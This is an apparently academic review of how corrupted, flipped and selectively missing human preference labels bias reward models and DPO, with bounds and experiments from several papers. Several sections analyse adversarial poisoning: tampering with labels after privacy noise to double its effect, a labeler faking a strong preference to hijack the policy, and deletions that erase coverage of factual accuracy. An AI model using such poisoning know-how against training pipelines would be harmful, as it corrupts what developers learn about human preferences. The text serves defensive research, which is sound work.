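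The same two-to-one rule applies to error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that a receiver can repair it. An erasure is a symbol that the receiver knows is missing, and an error is a wrong symbol that the receiver can't tell from a correct one. If any two valid messages differ in at least D places, the receiver can repair any combination of t errors and e erasures as long as 2t + e is less than D. For example, a bit sent five times can be recovered after two errors or four erasures. A vote among 1,000 people resembles one bit sent 1,000 times. The 300 people who honestly prefer B act like 300 errors, which add 600 to 2t + e. That leaves room for fewer than 400 erasures or fewer than 200 further errors.

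The ratio is smaller for a developer who sees only the recorded votes. Suppose 70% of the recorded labels name A and a fraction m of all labels is missing. If everyone who did not answer prefers B, A keeps an overall majority as long as 0.7(1 − m) > 0.5, so up to 28.6% of the labels can be missing. The limit for wrong labels is still 20%. The 40% figure assumes a true preference of 70%. Selectively deleting 40% of the labels would then leave the recorded vote even, so the developer would see no majority.

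When the interval includes 50%, even unlimited data cannot show which output is better, but the developer may still have to choose. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, study such decisions, including cases with binary outcomes, some of which are corrupted. In their simplest example, a policymaker has an estimate with standard error σ, and the true effect may differ from the quantity being estimated by up to k. The aim is to minimize worst-case expected regret, where regret is the welfare lost by not making the best choice. Adopting the new policy only when the estimate is positive is optimal if k is at most about 1.25σ. Above that limit, it is better to hedge, for example by giving the new policy to a random part of the population.

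In a nearly even vote among 1,000 people, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so this limit is about 2 points. The developer reaches it with 2% of the labels wrong or about 4% missing. With 100,000 labels, those shares fall to about 0.2% and 0.4%, because the sampling error shrinks while the interval does not. In a large dataset with a close vote, a small share of bad labels therefore matters more than the sampling error.

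### Hiding values and forging them

The only assumption behind the intervals above is that each label names A or B. With measurements such as heights or incomes, statisticians can often assume more, and the damage from missing values and from false ones can then differ by much more than a factor of two.

Ma and colleagues compare two models for estimating a mean. In both, a fraction 1 − ε of the data is drawn from the true distribution, and each of these values is observed with probability q, regardless of what it is. Under arbitrary contamination, an adversary can fill the remaining fraction ε with anything, including invented values. Under realisable contamination, this fraction also comes from the true distribution, and the adversary can bias the sample only by choosing which of its values to hide.

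Their results are minimax rates, which describe the smallest error that any method can guarantee in the worst case. The error is squared, and the guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ. They do not use the average error because there is always some chance that no value is visible at all, which would make the worst-case average infinite. Each rate has two parts. One is the ordinary random error,

$$M_0 = \frac{\sigma^2 \log(1/\delta)}{nq(1-\epsilon)}$$

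where σ² is the variance and nq(1 − ε) is the expected number of well-behaved visible values. The other part comes from the contamination and depends on

$$\kappa = \frac{\epsilon}{q(1-\epsilon)}$$

which compares the contaminated share with the well-behaved visible share.

With q = 0.8, ε = 0.2 and n = 10,000, about 6,400 values are both well behaved and visible, and κ is 0.3125. The table gives the part due to contamination, in units of the variance and without constant factors. Sub-Gaussian distributions can have any shape as long as their tails are about as thin as a Gaussian's or thinner.

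| Distribution of the values | Arbitrary contamination | Realisable contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | κ² = 0.098 | log²(1 + κ) / log(nq(1 − ε)) = 0.008 |
| Sub-Gaussian | κ² log(1/κ) = 0.114 | smaller of κ² and log(1 + κ) = 0.098 |
| Finite variance | κ = 0.313 | smaller of κ² and κ = 0.098 |

At 95% confidence the random error is about 0.0005, so contamination accounts for most of the error in every entry. Forged values do about twelve times as much damage as hidden ones for Gaussian data, but nearly the same amount for sub-Gaussian data.

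These ratios are rough because the constant factors can be enormous. For high-dimensional data, Ma and colleagues cite a fast algorithm whose guarantee covers contamination of at most one data point in 300, and its error bound includes a factor of 3 × 10¹⁴. The table is therefore more useful for seeing how the errors grow than for predicting their size.

Gaussian data do so well because hiding values has a limited effect in the tails of the distribution. In the example, every value has a 64% to 84% chance of being visible, so selective hiding can make some values look at most 1.31 times as common, relative to others, as they really are. For two Gaussian curves with standard deviation 1 and means of 0 and 0.5, the second curve is more than 1.31 times as high as the first above 0.8. No pattern of hiding could therefore make data from one look like data from the other in that region, which contains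 about a fifth of the values from the first curve.

If the means are 0 and 0.05, the curves differ by this much only beyond about 5.4 standard deviations. Roughly one value in 40 million lies that far above the mean. Telling the two means apart is still possible but takes a huge sample, which is why the formula uses the logarithm of the sample size. Halving the Gaussian entry of 0.008 would require increasing the number of well-behaved visible values from 6,400 to 6,400 squared, or about 41 million.

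The simplest estimator that uses the tails is the midpoint between the smallest and largest visible values. Ma and colleagues show that, when ε, q and δ are fixed, it achieves the Gaussian rate for realisable contamination without using any of them. It would be a very poor choice if values could be false. In the earlier example of five length measurements, recording 6.31 as 63.1 moves the midpoint from about 6.3 to 34.7.

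The two models also break down at different points. Under arbitrary contamination, the guaranteed error becomes infinite once ε reaches q/(1 + q), which is 44% when q is 0.8. There can then be as many forged values as genuine visible ones, since ε equals q(1 − ε). An adversary could copy the pattern of the genuine data any distance away, and nobody could tell which cluster was real. This requires corrupting half the data, as with the median, when every genuine value is visible, but only a sixth when a fifth of them are. Random missingness makes forgery easier because it hides some genuine values, while the adversary can make every forged one visible.

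Under realisable contamination, the share of contamination an estimator can tolerate has no such fixed limit and approaches 1 as the sample grows. Every visible value is genuine, so the estimate can go arbitrarily wrong only if there is a real chance that no value is visible. If q is 0.8, ε is 99% and n is a million, about 8,000 values are still well behaved and visible, and the formula gives a squared error of about 2.6 variances. An estimate that is off by 1.6 standard deviations is rarely of much use, but under arbitrary contamination the error would have no limit.

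### What the 2026 papers add

Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas (2026) confirm in *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* that, unlike under Huber's model, enough data can make the error arbitrarily small in the Gaussian case, even if most of the sample is contaminated. But the result is harder to use with many variables, because the earlier method requires checking the tails in every direction separately, and the number of directions to check grows exponentially with the number of variables.

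Several broad families of algorithms cannot avoid this problem without far more data. In *High-dimensional estimation with missing data*, Verchand, Pensia and colleagues (2026) find that for d variables and an error of ρ, roughly d·e^(1/ρ²) observations are enough in principle, but the efficient algorithms in those families need about d^(1/ρ²). With 100 variables and an error of half a standard deviation, that is about 5,500 observations against 100 million, ignoring constants. Diakonikolas and colleagues independently reach a similar conclusion, but nobody has proved that every fast algorithm must do this badly. Diakonikolas and colleagues also give an algorithm that nearly matches the limit. It replaces the tails with moments, which are averages of powers of the data, and uses them to find the few directions that need a full search.

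Linear regression mostly avoids this problem. Verchand and colleagues allow the chance of a missing observation to depend on both the explanatory variables and the outcome, and find that minimizing a simple loss function nearly achieves the best possible error in reasonable time. Reward models also predict an outcome from features, but this result may not extend to them because it is for regression with a Gaussian outcome.

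Not knowing why data are missing can make confidence intervals much wider. *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (Ma, Verchand and colleagues, 2026) studies intervals that must be valid for any realisable pattern of missingness. Suppose Gaussian values are missing completely at random. A statistician who knows this, and knows how many are missing on average, can use an interval whose length shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. If the statistician doesn't know that the values are missing completely at random, the length shrinks only like 1/√(log n). For a million observations, the two expressions are 0.001 and 0.27. If the statistician also knows only an upper limit on the standard deviation, the length does not shrink toward zero.

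### Preference labels have no tails

The Gaussian advantage depends on values far from the center, where a small difference in the mean greatly changes how often values occur. A preference label has only two possible values, A or B, so there is no extreme value that would be common under one explanation and nearly impossible under another. For example, 300 recorded labels for each output could come from an even preference with no selection, or from a 70% preference for A with 400 votes for A missing.

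Ma and colleagues' intervals for bounded data confirm this. If every value lies between a and b, the best interval that is valid for any pattern of missingness has length about (b − a)(1/√n + m), where n is the sample size and m is the largest share that can be missing. As n grows, the length approaches exactly (b − a)m. For labels coded 0 and 1, this limit is m, the width Manski found. The interval stays that wide even if the labels are missing completely at random, as long as the developer cannot rule out other patterns.

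Asking for ratings instead of choices would not help much, because a rating scale also has a lowest and a highest value. On a scale from 1 to 8 with 20% of the ratings missing, the interval for the mean is 1.4 points wide regardless of sample size.

The favorable regression result does not carry over either. Suppose some outputs are flattering and the rest are plain. When a flattering output is compared with a plain one, people who prefer the flattering one answer 85% of the time, and people who prefer the plain one 60%. When two outputs of the same kind are compared, everyone is equally likely to answer. The recorded votes then fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, but with a bonus of 0.35 added to the score of every flattering output. More data makes the estimate of this false bonus more precise but does not remove it.

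Checking the model's fit wouldn't reveal the problem either. Random flips make the votes on different pairs inconsistent with each other, as the last section showed, but here the votes remain consistent. A developer who logs every question might notice higher response rates on the pairs where more people chose the flattering output, but the same pattern would appear if everyone found those pairs more interesting.

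### A floor under the chance of an answer

The bonus of 0.35 comes from a bound that does carry over to preferences. Let w_A be the chance that a person who prefers A leaves a label, and w_B the chance for a person who prefers B. Out of n people, about npw_A labels name A and n(1 − p)w_B name B. The recorded gap is the logarithm of their ratio:

$$\log\frac{p\,w_A}{(1-p)\,w_B} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{w_A}{w_B}$$

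The first term on the right is the true reward gap, so selective missingness shifts the gap by log(w_A/w_B). If the chances w_A and w_B both lie between a floor and a ceiling, the shift is at most log(ceiling/floor) in either direction.

This condition is equivalent to the realisable model of Ma and colleagues, with a floor of q(1 − ε) and a ceiling of q(1 − ε) + ε. The ceiling is 1 + κ times the floor, so the largest shift is log(1 + κ). Their Gaussian rate divides the square of log(1 + κ) by the logarithm of the sample size. The shift for a preference label has no such divisor, so it stays the same as the sample grows.

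In the earlier vote on two versions of a reply, people who preferred the new version were half as likely to vote as the others. This shifted the gap in favor of the new version by log(0.5), or −0.69, from a true value of 0.41 to a recorded value of −0.29. For a true preference of 70%, the gap is 0.85, and missing votes can reverse it only if the floor is below three sevenths of the ceiling.

Even a modest floor narrows Manski's interval considerably. In the income survey that Ma and colleagues discuss, response rates were between 60% and 85%, which corresponds to ε = 0.25 and q = 0.8. Suppose response rates for a preference question have the same limits, 70% of people respond overall, and 70% of those who respond choose A.

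| What the developer knows | Possible share preferring A |
|---|---|
| The votes and the 70% response rate | 49% to 79% |
| The votes and the limits of 60% and 85% | 62% to 77% |
| The votes, the response rate and the limits | 65% to 75% |

The developer can be sure that most people prefer A in the other two rows, but not in the first. Logging the unanswered questions narrows the interval further because the response rates for the two answers must average to the observed 70%.

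The bound grows slowly at first as the floor falls. With a ceiling of 100%, a floor of 90% allows a shift of 0.11, a floor of 50% allows 0.69 and a floor of 10% allows 2.30. Without a floor, the shift has no limit. If nobody who prefers A answers, every recorded label is for B, and the fitted gap is infinite in the wrong direction even though every label is genuine.

A limit on the total share of missing labels does not replace a floor, because losing only the few dissenting votes on a one-sided pair can still make the gap infinite. Any floor prevents this if enough people are asked, because some people with the minority opinion will then be recorded. But with a floor of 10%, most votes on a pair can still be lost, which could easily reverse a clear majority. Protecting the order of two outputs therefore takes a high floor or few missing labels.

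A similar limit on flips does much less to preserve the gap. Diakonikolas and colleagues compare realisable missingness to Massart noise, where an adversary chooses each label's chance of being flipped, up to a limit. The next table limits the chance of either defect to 10% and lets that chance depend on the person's answer.

| Probability of preferring A | True gap | Largest shift from missing labels | Largest shift from flipped labels |
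|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.11 | 2.49 |

On an even pair, flips can shift the gap about twice as far as missing labels can, as the two-to-one rule suggests. On one-sided pairs, flips can do much more damage, as with single labels in the last section. They can keep the recorded gap at 2.20 or less however large the true gap is, so the error they can cause has no upper limit. The largest error that missing labels can cause is the same at every true gap.

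Chérief-Abdellatif and Näf (2025), in *Parametric MMD Estimation with Missing Values*, find a related contrast for continuous data. Maximum likelihood, the principle behind ordinary reward model training, is somewhat robust to selective missingness when there is one variable, but it is not robust to contaminated data. They do not know how to extend the missingness result to several variables.

The floor also protects less when people never compare two outputs directly. If people compare each output only with the next one in a chain, the shifts can add up. Over ten steps with response rates between 60% and 85%, the gap between the first and last outputs could be off by 3.5, which changes the odds by a factor of about 33. Direct comparisons between distant outputs would lower the limit for those pairs to 0.35.

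All of this depends on knowing the floor, which an average response rate does not reveal. If 70% of people respond, it could be that 70% of those who prefer each output answered, or that everyone who prefers A answered and nobody else did. The developer cannot tell which from the recorded votes, and so has to secure a floor while collecting the labels, for example by following up a random sample of the unanswered questions until people answer.

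## Guarantees for preference-learning algorithms under corrupted labels

Nobody can tell a false vote from honest disagreement by looking only at the votes on a single pair of outputs. But a reward model learns from many pairs at once, so an algorithm has more information to use. Since 2024, several papers have proposed algorithms for corrupted labels and proved upper limits on the remaining error. Most of these limits concern the policy's shortfall in expected reward. They depend heavily on the kind of corruption, which ranges from random flips at a known rate to an adversary who picks the labels to change.

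### Correcting for a known flip rate

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) deals with the easiest case, in which every label flips with the same known probability h, below one half. It replaces DPO's loss with one that equals the clean loss on average. If L(z) is the ordinary loss on the recorded label and L(z′) is the loss on the opposite label, the corrected loss is

$$L_h(z) = \frac{(1-h)\,L(z) - h\,L(z')}{1-2h}$$

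If the labeler's real choice was z, the dataset contains z with probability 1 − h and z′ with probability h. The terms in L(z′) then cancel, and the expected loss is

$$(1-h)\,L_h(z) + h\,L_h(z') = \frac{(1-h)^2 - h^2}{1-2h}\,L(z) = L(z)$$

For example, take a pair with a gap of 2.2 in favor of A and a flip rate of 10%. The ordinary loss is 0.105 on a label for A and 2.303 on a label for B, and the corrected losses are −0.17 and 2.58. If the labeler chose A, the expected corrected loss is 0.9 × (−0.17) + 0.1 × 2.58 = 0.105, which is the ordinary loss on a label for A.

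Zhou and colleagues show that this is the same as shifting and scaling the labels. At a flip rate of 10%, each label for A counts as 1.125 votes for A, and each label for B counts as −0.125. If 820 of 1,000 recorded labels name A, the votes for A total 900, the number of people who really chose A.

The scaling also increases the variance of the labels. A corrected label has variance q(1 − q)/(1 − 2h)², where q is the share of recorded labels that favor A, so the variance grows without limit as h approaches one half.

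| Flip rate | A label for A counts as | A label for B counts as | Labels worth one clean label, even pair | Labels worth one clean label, p = 0.9 | The same if that share is missing at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.125 | −0.125 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 1.75 | −0.75 | 6.3 | 16 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 3 | −2 | 25 | 68 | 1.7 |
| 49% | 25.5 | −24.5 | 2,500 | 6,900 | 2.0 |

The correction works only if the assumed flip rate h is right and is the same for every pair. The rate varies if people make more mistakes on difficult comparisons. The correction can also go wrong in a model flexible enough to fit each label separately. On a pair with a single label for A, the gradient of the ordinary loss shrinks toward zero as the reward gap in favor of A grows. At h = 10%, the gradient of the corrected loss never drops below 0.125 in magnitude, so the corrected loss keeps falling past zero as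 the gap grows. The proofs avoid this problem by limiting the size of the parameters.

A common alternative is label smoothing, which treats each label as, for example, 90% of a vote for the recorded choice and 10% of a vote for the other. This moves the labels in the opposite direction from the correction. With 820 recorded votes for A, it lowers the fitted gap from 1.52 to 1.13, further from the true gap of 2.20. *Provably Robust DPO* reports that the corrected loss did better than both ordinary DPO and smoothing in its experiments, one of which used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with GPT-4 as judge.

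The paper also gave the first bound on the resulting policy's shortfall, which shrinks like n^(−1/4) as the number of labels n grows. Zhou and colleagues improved the rate to n^(−1/2) for the same algorithm, so halving the bound takes four times as many labels instead of 16. Since n^(−1/2) is also the rate for clean labels, random flips at a known rate increase the bound by only a constant factor.

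### Treating wrong labels as outliers

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, do without a known flip rate. They assume that only a few labels are corrupted, though in arbitrary ways. Their method, R³M, gives every label i its own correction u_i and minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen},i} - r_{\text{rejected},i} + u_i\big) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} |u_i|$$

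The second sum is an ℓ1 penalty, which sets many of the corrections to exactly zero. Training alternates between updating the corrections and updating the reward model. Updating the corrections takes little compute because there is an exact formula for them. Let λ now stand for the penalty relative to a single label's loss. The best correction is then log(1/λ − 1) minus the gap between the chosen and rejected outputs, or zero if the result is negative.

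With λ = 0.1, a label that contradicts a score gap of 3 gets a correction of 5.2, which reduces its gradient on the scores from 0.95 in ordinary training to 0.1. No label's gradient can exceed λ. This protects the model from flipped labels on obvious pairs, but it also weakens labels that reflect genuine disagreement.

The main theorem covers the case where each of K combinations of prompt and output has its own score. If s labels are outliers, the squared error in the reward gaps, averaged over the compared pairs, is at most

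$$\frac{4}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{4s}{n} + \frac{C_0 K}{n}\right)$$

where C₀ is a constant and γ is a number that gets smaller as the gaps and the corruption get larger. The first term vanishes only if the number of outliers grows more slowly than the dataset. With 100 outliers among 10,000 labels and 1,000 among a million, s/n falls from 1% to 0.1%. If 1% of the labels are always outliers, it stays at 1%. The second term is the usual sampling error. It doesn't shrink if every output appears in only one comparison, because K is then 2n, although Bukharin and colleagues say that the result extends to rewards that are linear in known features.

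The theorem does not show that R³M is better than ordinary training. It sets λ to 1/n in the formula above, which makes the penalty on each correction equal to the most that the correction could reduce the loss. The best corrections are then all zero, and R³M reduces to ordinary training with a limit on the rewards. The constant multiplying s/n is also very large, exceeding eight million if the largest gap is 2.2 and the corruption can turn a 90% chance of a correct label into a 90% chance of a wrong one.

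The evidence for R³M therefore comes from experiments, in which Bukharin and colleagues tuned λ. In one test on three simulated robots, they flipped the labels on the quarter of pairs with the largest differences in true reward. Policies from ordinary training earned 8% to 21% of what a policy trained on the true reward earned, and policies from R³M earned 16% to 26%. With unaltered human labels, adding R³M to DPO raised its win rate against the starting model from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summarization. These gains are modest given that each win rate, measured on 800 prompts, has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

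### Trimming the least likely labels

In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker can inspect the dataset and alter the labels and output features of up to a fraction ε of the comparisons. They call this Huber contamination, but the usual term in robust statistics is strong contamination.

The method uses trimmed maximum likelihood, which looks for the reward parameters and the 1 − ε fraction of the data that fit each other best. Searching every subset would take too long, so the algorithm alternates between keeping the 1 − ε fraction of labels that are most likely under the current parameters and refitting the parameters to those labels. It stops when a round improves the log-likelihood by less than ε². The solution may not be the best overall, but small changes no longer improve it much, which is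 all the proof requires. Because the attacker can also alter features, the algorithm first rescales the features and filters out extreme ones.

The next table compares the methods described so far on one pair. Of 1,000 people, 900 prefer A, so the true gap is 2.20. The developer expects 5% of the labels to be wrong. For R³M, λ is 0.5.

| What happens to the labels | Ordinary training | Loss corrected for 5% flips | R³M | Trimming 5% |
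|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.20 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.89 |
| 50 votes for A become votes for B | 1.73 | 2.08 | 2.34 | 2.14 |
| 50 votes for B become votes for A | 2.94 | infinite | 3.61 | infinite |

On a single pair, the labels that look wrong are the dissenting ones, so all three methods raise the gap. This helps when the adversary has flipped votes for A and does harm otherwise. With many pairs, shared features can make it possible to detect a label that conflicts with the rest of the data. The theorem also limits the size of the parameters, so the gap cannot be infinite.

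The trained policy's performance depends on the data's coverage, meaning how much the compared outputs vary in the features that matter. Mandal and colleagues prove three bounds under different assumptions. The table shows how each bound depends on ε and omits the other factors.

| What the comparisons cover | Policy error grows like | 1% corrupted | 0.01% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature direction | ε · exp(√log(1/ε)), nearly ε | 0.086 | 0.002 |
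| The target policy's average features | √ε | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| The directions in which the target policy differs from the data | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.10 |

In the last two cases the data may not determine the reward in every direction. The algorithm therefore collects all the reward functions that fit the data nearly as well as the best one and looks for a policy that does well under the worst of them, an approach called pessimism. The search requires estimates of how the best achievable reward changes as the reward function changes. In the ε^(1/4) case, the algorithm must estimate these slopes from the outputs of another robust learning method. That method's errors are of the order √ε, and estimating slopes from its outputs introduces a further square root, which gives ε^(1/4). This procedure is also impractical, because the number of runs of that method grows like d⁵/ε³ for d features. For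 ten features and 1% corruption, that is about 100 billion runs before counting the other factors.

### An error that more data does not remove

Zhou and colleagues let an adversary change a share α of the labels, but not the outputs. They assume that an output's reward is a weighted sum of known features. The reward gap between two outputs is then the same weighted sum of their feature differences, so fitting the Bradley-Terry model is logistic regression on those differences. DPO reduces to the same problem if the policy's log-odds are linear in the features. A single bound on the error in the weights therefore yields bounds for both methods.

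If the comparisons cover every feature direction, the bound for a reward model and its policy is

$$\text{policy error} \le \frac{C}{\gamma\,\xi}\left(\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, where C is an unspecified constant. The number γ is p(1 − p) at the largest possible gap, so it is the information in a label on the most one-sided pair. It is 0.09 if gaps can reach 2.2 and 0.01 if they can reach 4.6. The number ξ measures coverage, as the average squared difference between compared outputs in the direction where they vary least.

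The algorithm behind this bound is ordinary training with a limit on the parameters. Its error grows only in proportion to α, even though it does not trim or correct any data. One reason is that flipping a label changes the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap by exactly 1, and the feature differences are also bounded. The toy reward model for length, which one flipped label ruined, had very poor coverage in this sense because one comparison, with a 5,000-word difference, accounted for 96% of the squared variation in length.

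Randomly missing labels only change n to n(1 − m), where m is the share of labels missing, as long as coverage stays the same. The table shows the expression in parentheses at 95% confidence.

| Labels collected | All labels clean | Half missing at random | 1% altered by an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.027 |
| 1 million | 0.0017 | 0.0024 | 0.0117 |
| 100 million | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0102 |

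With a million labels, about 700 altered ones add as much to the bound as 500,000 missing ones. These are upper limits, so the actual damage could be smaller in either case. But the persistent term is not just a weakness of the proof. Zhou and colleagues cite a lower bound for a related, easier problem where the error also grows at least in proportion to α, however much data there is.

The bound is useful only when α is very small. Because the feature differences have length at most 1, ξ cannot exceed 1/d. With 100 features, gaps of up to 2.2 and 1% of the labels altered, the corruption term is at least 11 before multiplying by C, whereas the policy's loss cannot exceed 4.4 when rewards lie between −2.2 and 2.2.

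With weaker coverage, the α term becomes √α, so at 1% corruption it rises from 0.01 to 0.1. A pessimistic reward-based method then needs only data relevant to the policy it is compared against. DPO needs data covering every policy it might produce, because it cannot avoid outputs whose reward is uncertain.

Zhou and colleagues also found a mistake in Mandal and colleagues' original proof. The proof needed the minimum curvature of the loss, p(1 − p), but used the maximum, one quarter. If reward gaps can reach 4.6, the true minimum is about 25 times smaller. The bound therefore lacked a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. In a revised version dated July 2026, Mandal and colleagues include such a factor in the theorem for full coverage.

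### Tampering before and after privacy noise

Zhou and colleagues show that when a system randomly flips labels to protect privacy, an adversary can do more damage by altering them after the flipping than before it.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 people prefer A, the system flips each label with probability 25%, and the adversary changes 50 votes for A into votes for B. If the adversary acts before the noise, A has 850 votes, the noise reduces them to about 675, and the corrected loss recovers the 850. If the adversary acts after the noise, A's votes fall to about 700 from the noise and then to about 650, which the corrected loss converts to about 800. The same 50 changes therefore lower A's corrected total by 100 votes instead of 50.

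The correction multiplies everything by 1/(1 − 2h), where h is the flip rate, and this factor is 2 here. Noise added after the tampering reduces the tampering's effect by the same factor, but labels altered after the noise is added get no such reduction. The corruption term in the bound therefore becomes α/(1 − 2h). Flip rates near one half give the strongest privacy, but a few altered labels could then outweigh all the others. A team that uses this kind of noise should therefore protect the stored labels especially well.

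### Labelers who lie to get their way

Labelers may lie to make the model suit their own taste, whereas the adversary in these bounds only wants to do damage. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies k labelers who each have their own reward function and may answer according to a false one. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average reward across labelers. A method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by lying, whatever the others do.

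They show that one liar among k labelers can ruin a method that estimates each labeler's rewards separately and adds them up. In a simplified version of their example, nine labelers get a reward of 1 from answer A and nothing from answer B. The tenth gets 0.01 from B and nothing from A. Answer B also has an unusual sign-off that no labeler values, but the tenth pretends to value it at 9.1. The reported total is then about 9.1 for B and 9 for A, so the policy chooses B, and the true total falls from 9 to 0.01.

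A dishonest labeler can easily fake such a strong preference by consistently choosing B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeler with a gap of 9.1 in favor of B would choose B almost every time, while honest labelers with a gap of 1 choose A only 73% of the time. Training on everyone's pooled labels is less vulnerable to this because each labeler's influence depends on their share of the labels. In the example, A would still win 66% of the pooled votes.

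Making a method fully strategyproof can greatly reduce the reward it achieves. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof rule for three or more possible outcomes must always follow one particular voter. Randomized rules are barely better. In the worst case, any strategyproof method with k labelers therefore achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward (a tenth with ten labelers), even with unlimited data.

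Their alternative, the pessimistic median, is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each labeler's reward weights separately, with a range of uncertainty, and takes the median weight for each feature across labelers. It then chooses the policy that does best under the worst median the ranges allow. In the example, the median weight on the sign-off is zero because nine of the ten labelers don't care about it, so lying achieves nothing.

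With n comparisons per labeler and d features, the most a labeler can gain by lying shrinks like √(d/n), provided that their comparisons cover all the policies that a lie could produce. If everyone is honest, the policy's shortfall is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\,\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

ignoring logarithms, where κ is larger when the labelers' comparisons cover the best policy poorly. The first term comes from using the median instead of the average, and the second comes from estimation error. Going from ten labelers to 100 reduces the first term by a factor of about three but multiplies the second by ten. To prevent that increase, each labeler would have to answer 100 times as many comparisons, for 1,000 times as many in total.

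The first term also depends on preferences being balanced around their average. Suppose 60% of labelers value a feature at −1 and 40% value it at 3. The average is 0.6, so the best policy includes the feature. But with many labelers the median is −1, so the method avoids the feature, and adding more labelers does not help. The proof does not account for such lopsided cases, which seem likely whenever a minority cares strongly about something.

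The incentive guarantee also requires that a policy can change each feature without affecting the others. This is often unrealistic, since more detailed answers also tend to be longer. The condition fails even in the example above, where the only choices are A and B.

### Missing labels in the same bounds

None of these papers analyzes selectively missing labels, but Zhou and colleagues' proof extends to them. Their corruption term sums the altered labels' effects on the training gradient, and deleting a label always has a smaller effect than flipping it. If an adversary deletes a share m of the labels, the same proof therefore gives a bound with m in place of α. As with votes on a single pair, the worst selective deletions leave an error that more data cannot remove.

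Deletions can also reduce coverage, which flips can't. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons involve a difference in factual accuracy, and labelers skip 990 of them because checking facts is tedious. Less than 1% of the labels are missing, but coverage in that direction falls by a factor of 100. Since ξ is in the denominator, both terms of the bound could become 100 times as large. If all ten remaining labels favor the accurate answer, flipping five of them is enough to erase the preference, whereas it would have taken 500 flips before the deletions.

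If the labelers skip all 1,000, ξ is zero and the bound is infinite. Pessimism can keep the policy from relying on a guess about how much people value accuracy, but it cannot supply the missing preference. A constant share of corrupted labels can also make such a preference uncertain, but the genuine labels limit the error if they are still a clear majority.

### Linear rewards and neural networks

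The corrected loss is right on average for any reward model, including a neural network, but the bounds on the resulting policy need stronger assumptions. Zhou et al., Mandal et al. and Kleine Buening et al. all assume that rewards are linear in known features, and Mandal et al. also assume that state transitions are linear. The theorem for R³M assumes a separate score for each output, which is a special case of a linear reward. A reward model could fit these assumptions if only its last layer is trained and its fixed features capture what people value. The proofs do not cover training the whole network, which also changes the features.

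Zhou and colleagues tested their ideas on GPT-2 Large, using 1,697 synthetic preferences about financial decisions. With a flip rate of about 38%, the corrected loss won 65.8% of comparisons against the starting model, and ordinary DPO won 60.4%. They then kept the same noise and also tampered with a tenth of the labels. The win rate was 64.4% when the tampering came before the noise and 58.6% when it came after. This agrees with the theory, but the two orders also left different shares of wrong labels, about 40% and 44%. Standard deviations across five runs were 2.6 to 5.6 points, so the experiment gives only modest support for applying the linear results to language models.

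## Experiments with random label errors, skipped queries and smaller datasets

If the formulas for a single pair also hold for neural networks, flipping 30% of the labels at random should do at least as much damage as deleting 84% of them, because (1 − 2h)² is 0.16 when the flip rate h is 0.3. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction by deliberately altering labels, first with simulated robots and later with language models.

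### Simulated teachers that err or skip

B-Pref, a robot benchmark by Lee and colleagues, provides the most direct comparison of wrong and missing labels. Its artificial labelers, called teachers, have access to the true reward and compare short clips of a simulated robot, which learns to walk on two legs or four, press a button, or sweep a ball into a hole. The perfect teacher always picks the clip with the higher true reward. Each of the others has one flaw, such as flipping 10% of its answers, skipping pairs in which both clips are poor, or declaring a tie when the rewards are close.

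Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, with ten runs per teacher. Both alternate between collecting labels on the robot's behavior and improving its policy. Both learned fairly well from the perfect, skipping and tying teachers, but often did poorly with teachers that could prefer the wrong clip. On the four-legged robot, skips and ties even led to better policies than perfect labels.

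Lee and colleagues show the returns only in graphs. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, repeated many of the tests and published numerical results. The table gives their results for PEBBLE. Walking scores are true returns out of 1,000, and the other scores are success rates.

| Task | Perfect labels | Poor pairs skipped | Close pairs tied | 10% flipped | 30% flipped, with more labels |
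|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 877 | 904 | 931 | 749 | 431 |
| Four-legged walking | 620 | 776 | 743 | – | 125 |
| Pressing a button | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 22% |
| Hammering | 37% | 55% | 53% | – | 9% |

Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the two-legged robot's return by 15%. Flipping 30% halved it, even with twice as many labels. In the hammering task, the robot rarely succeeded even with four times as many labels.

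The benefit of skipping is less certain. On the four-legged robot, the return rose from 620 to 776, but returns with perfect labels varied so much across the five runs that the difference is only 1.7 standard errors. Cheng and colleagues also tested two other algorithms, MRN and their own RIME. Across the three algorithms and four tasks, skipping caused no consistent harm. It did better than perfect labels five times, worse five times and equally well twice.

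The skipping teacher had the same question budget as the other teachers, for example 1,000 questions in sessions of 100. The published algorithm asks a fixed number of questions per session and has no step for replacing skipped ones, so skips seem to have used up part of the budget. If so, the robot learned just as well from fewer labels.

However, the two defects were not equally common. The teacher skips a pair when both clips earn less than 10% of the current policy's average reward for a clip of that length. The 10% is a reward threshold, so the share of skipped pairs could be much lower or higher than 10%.

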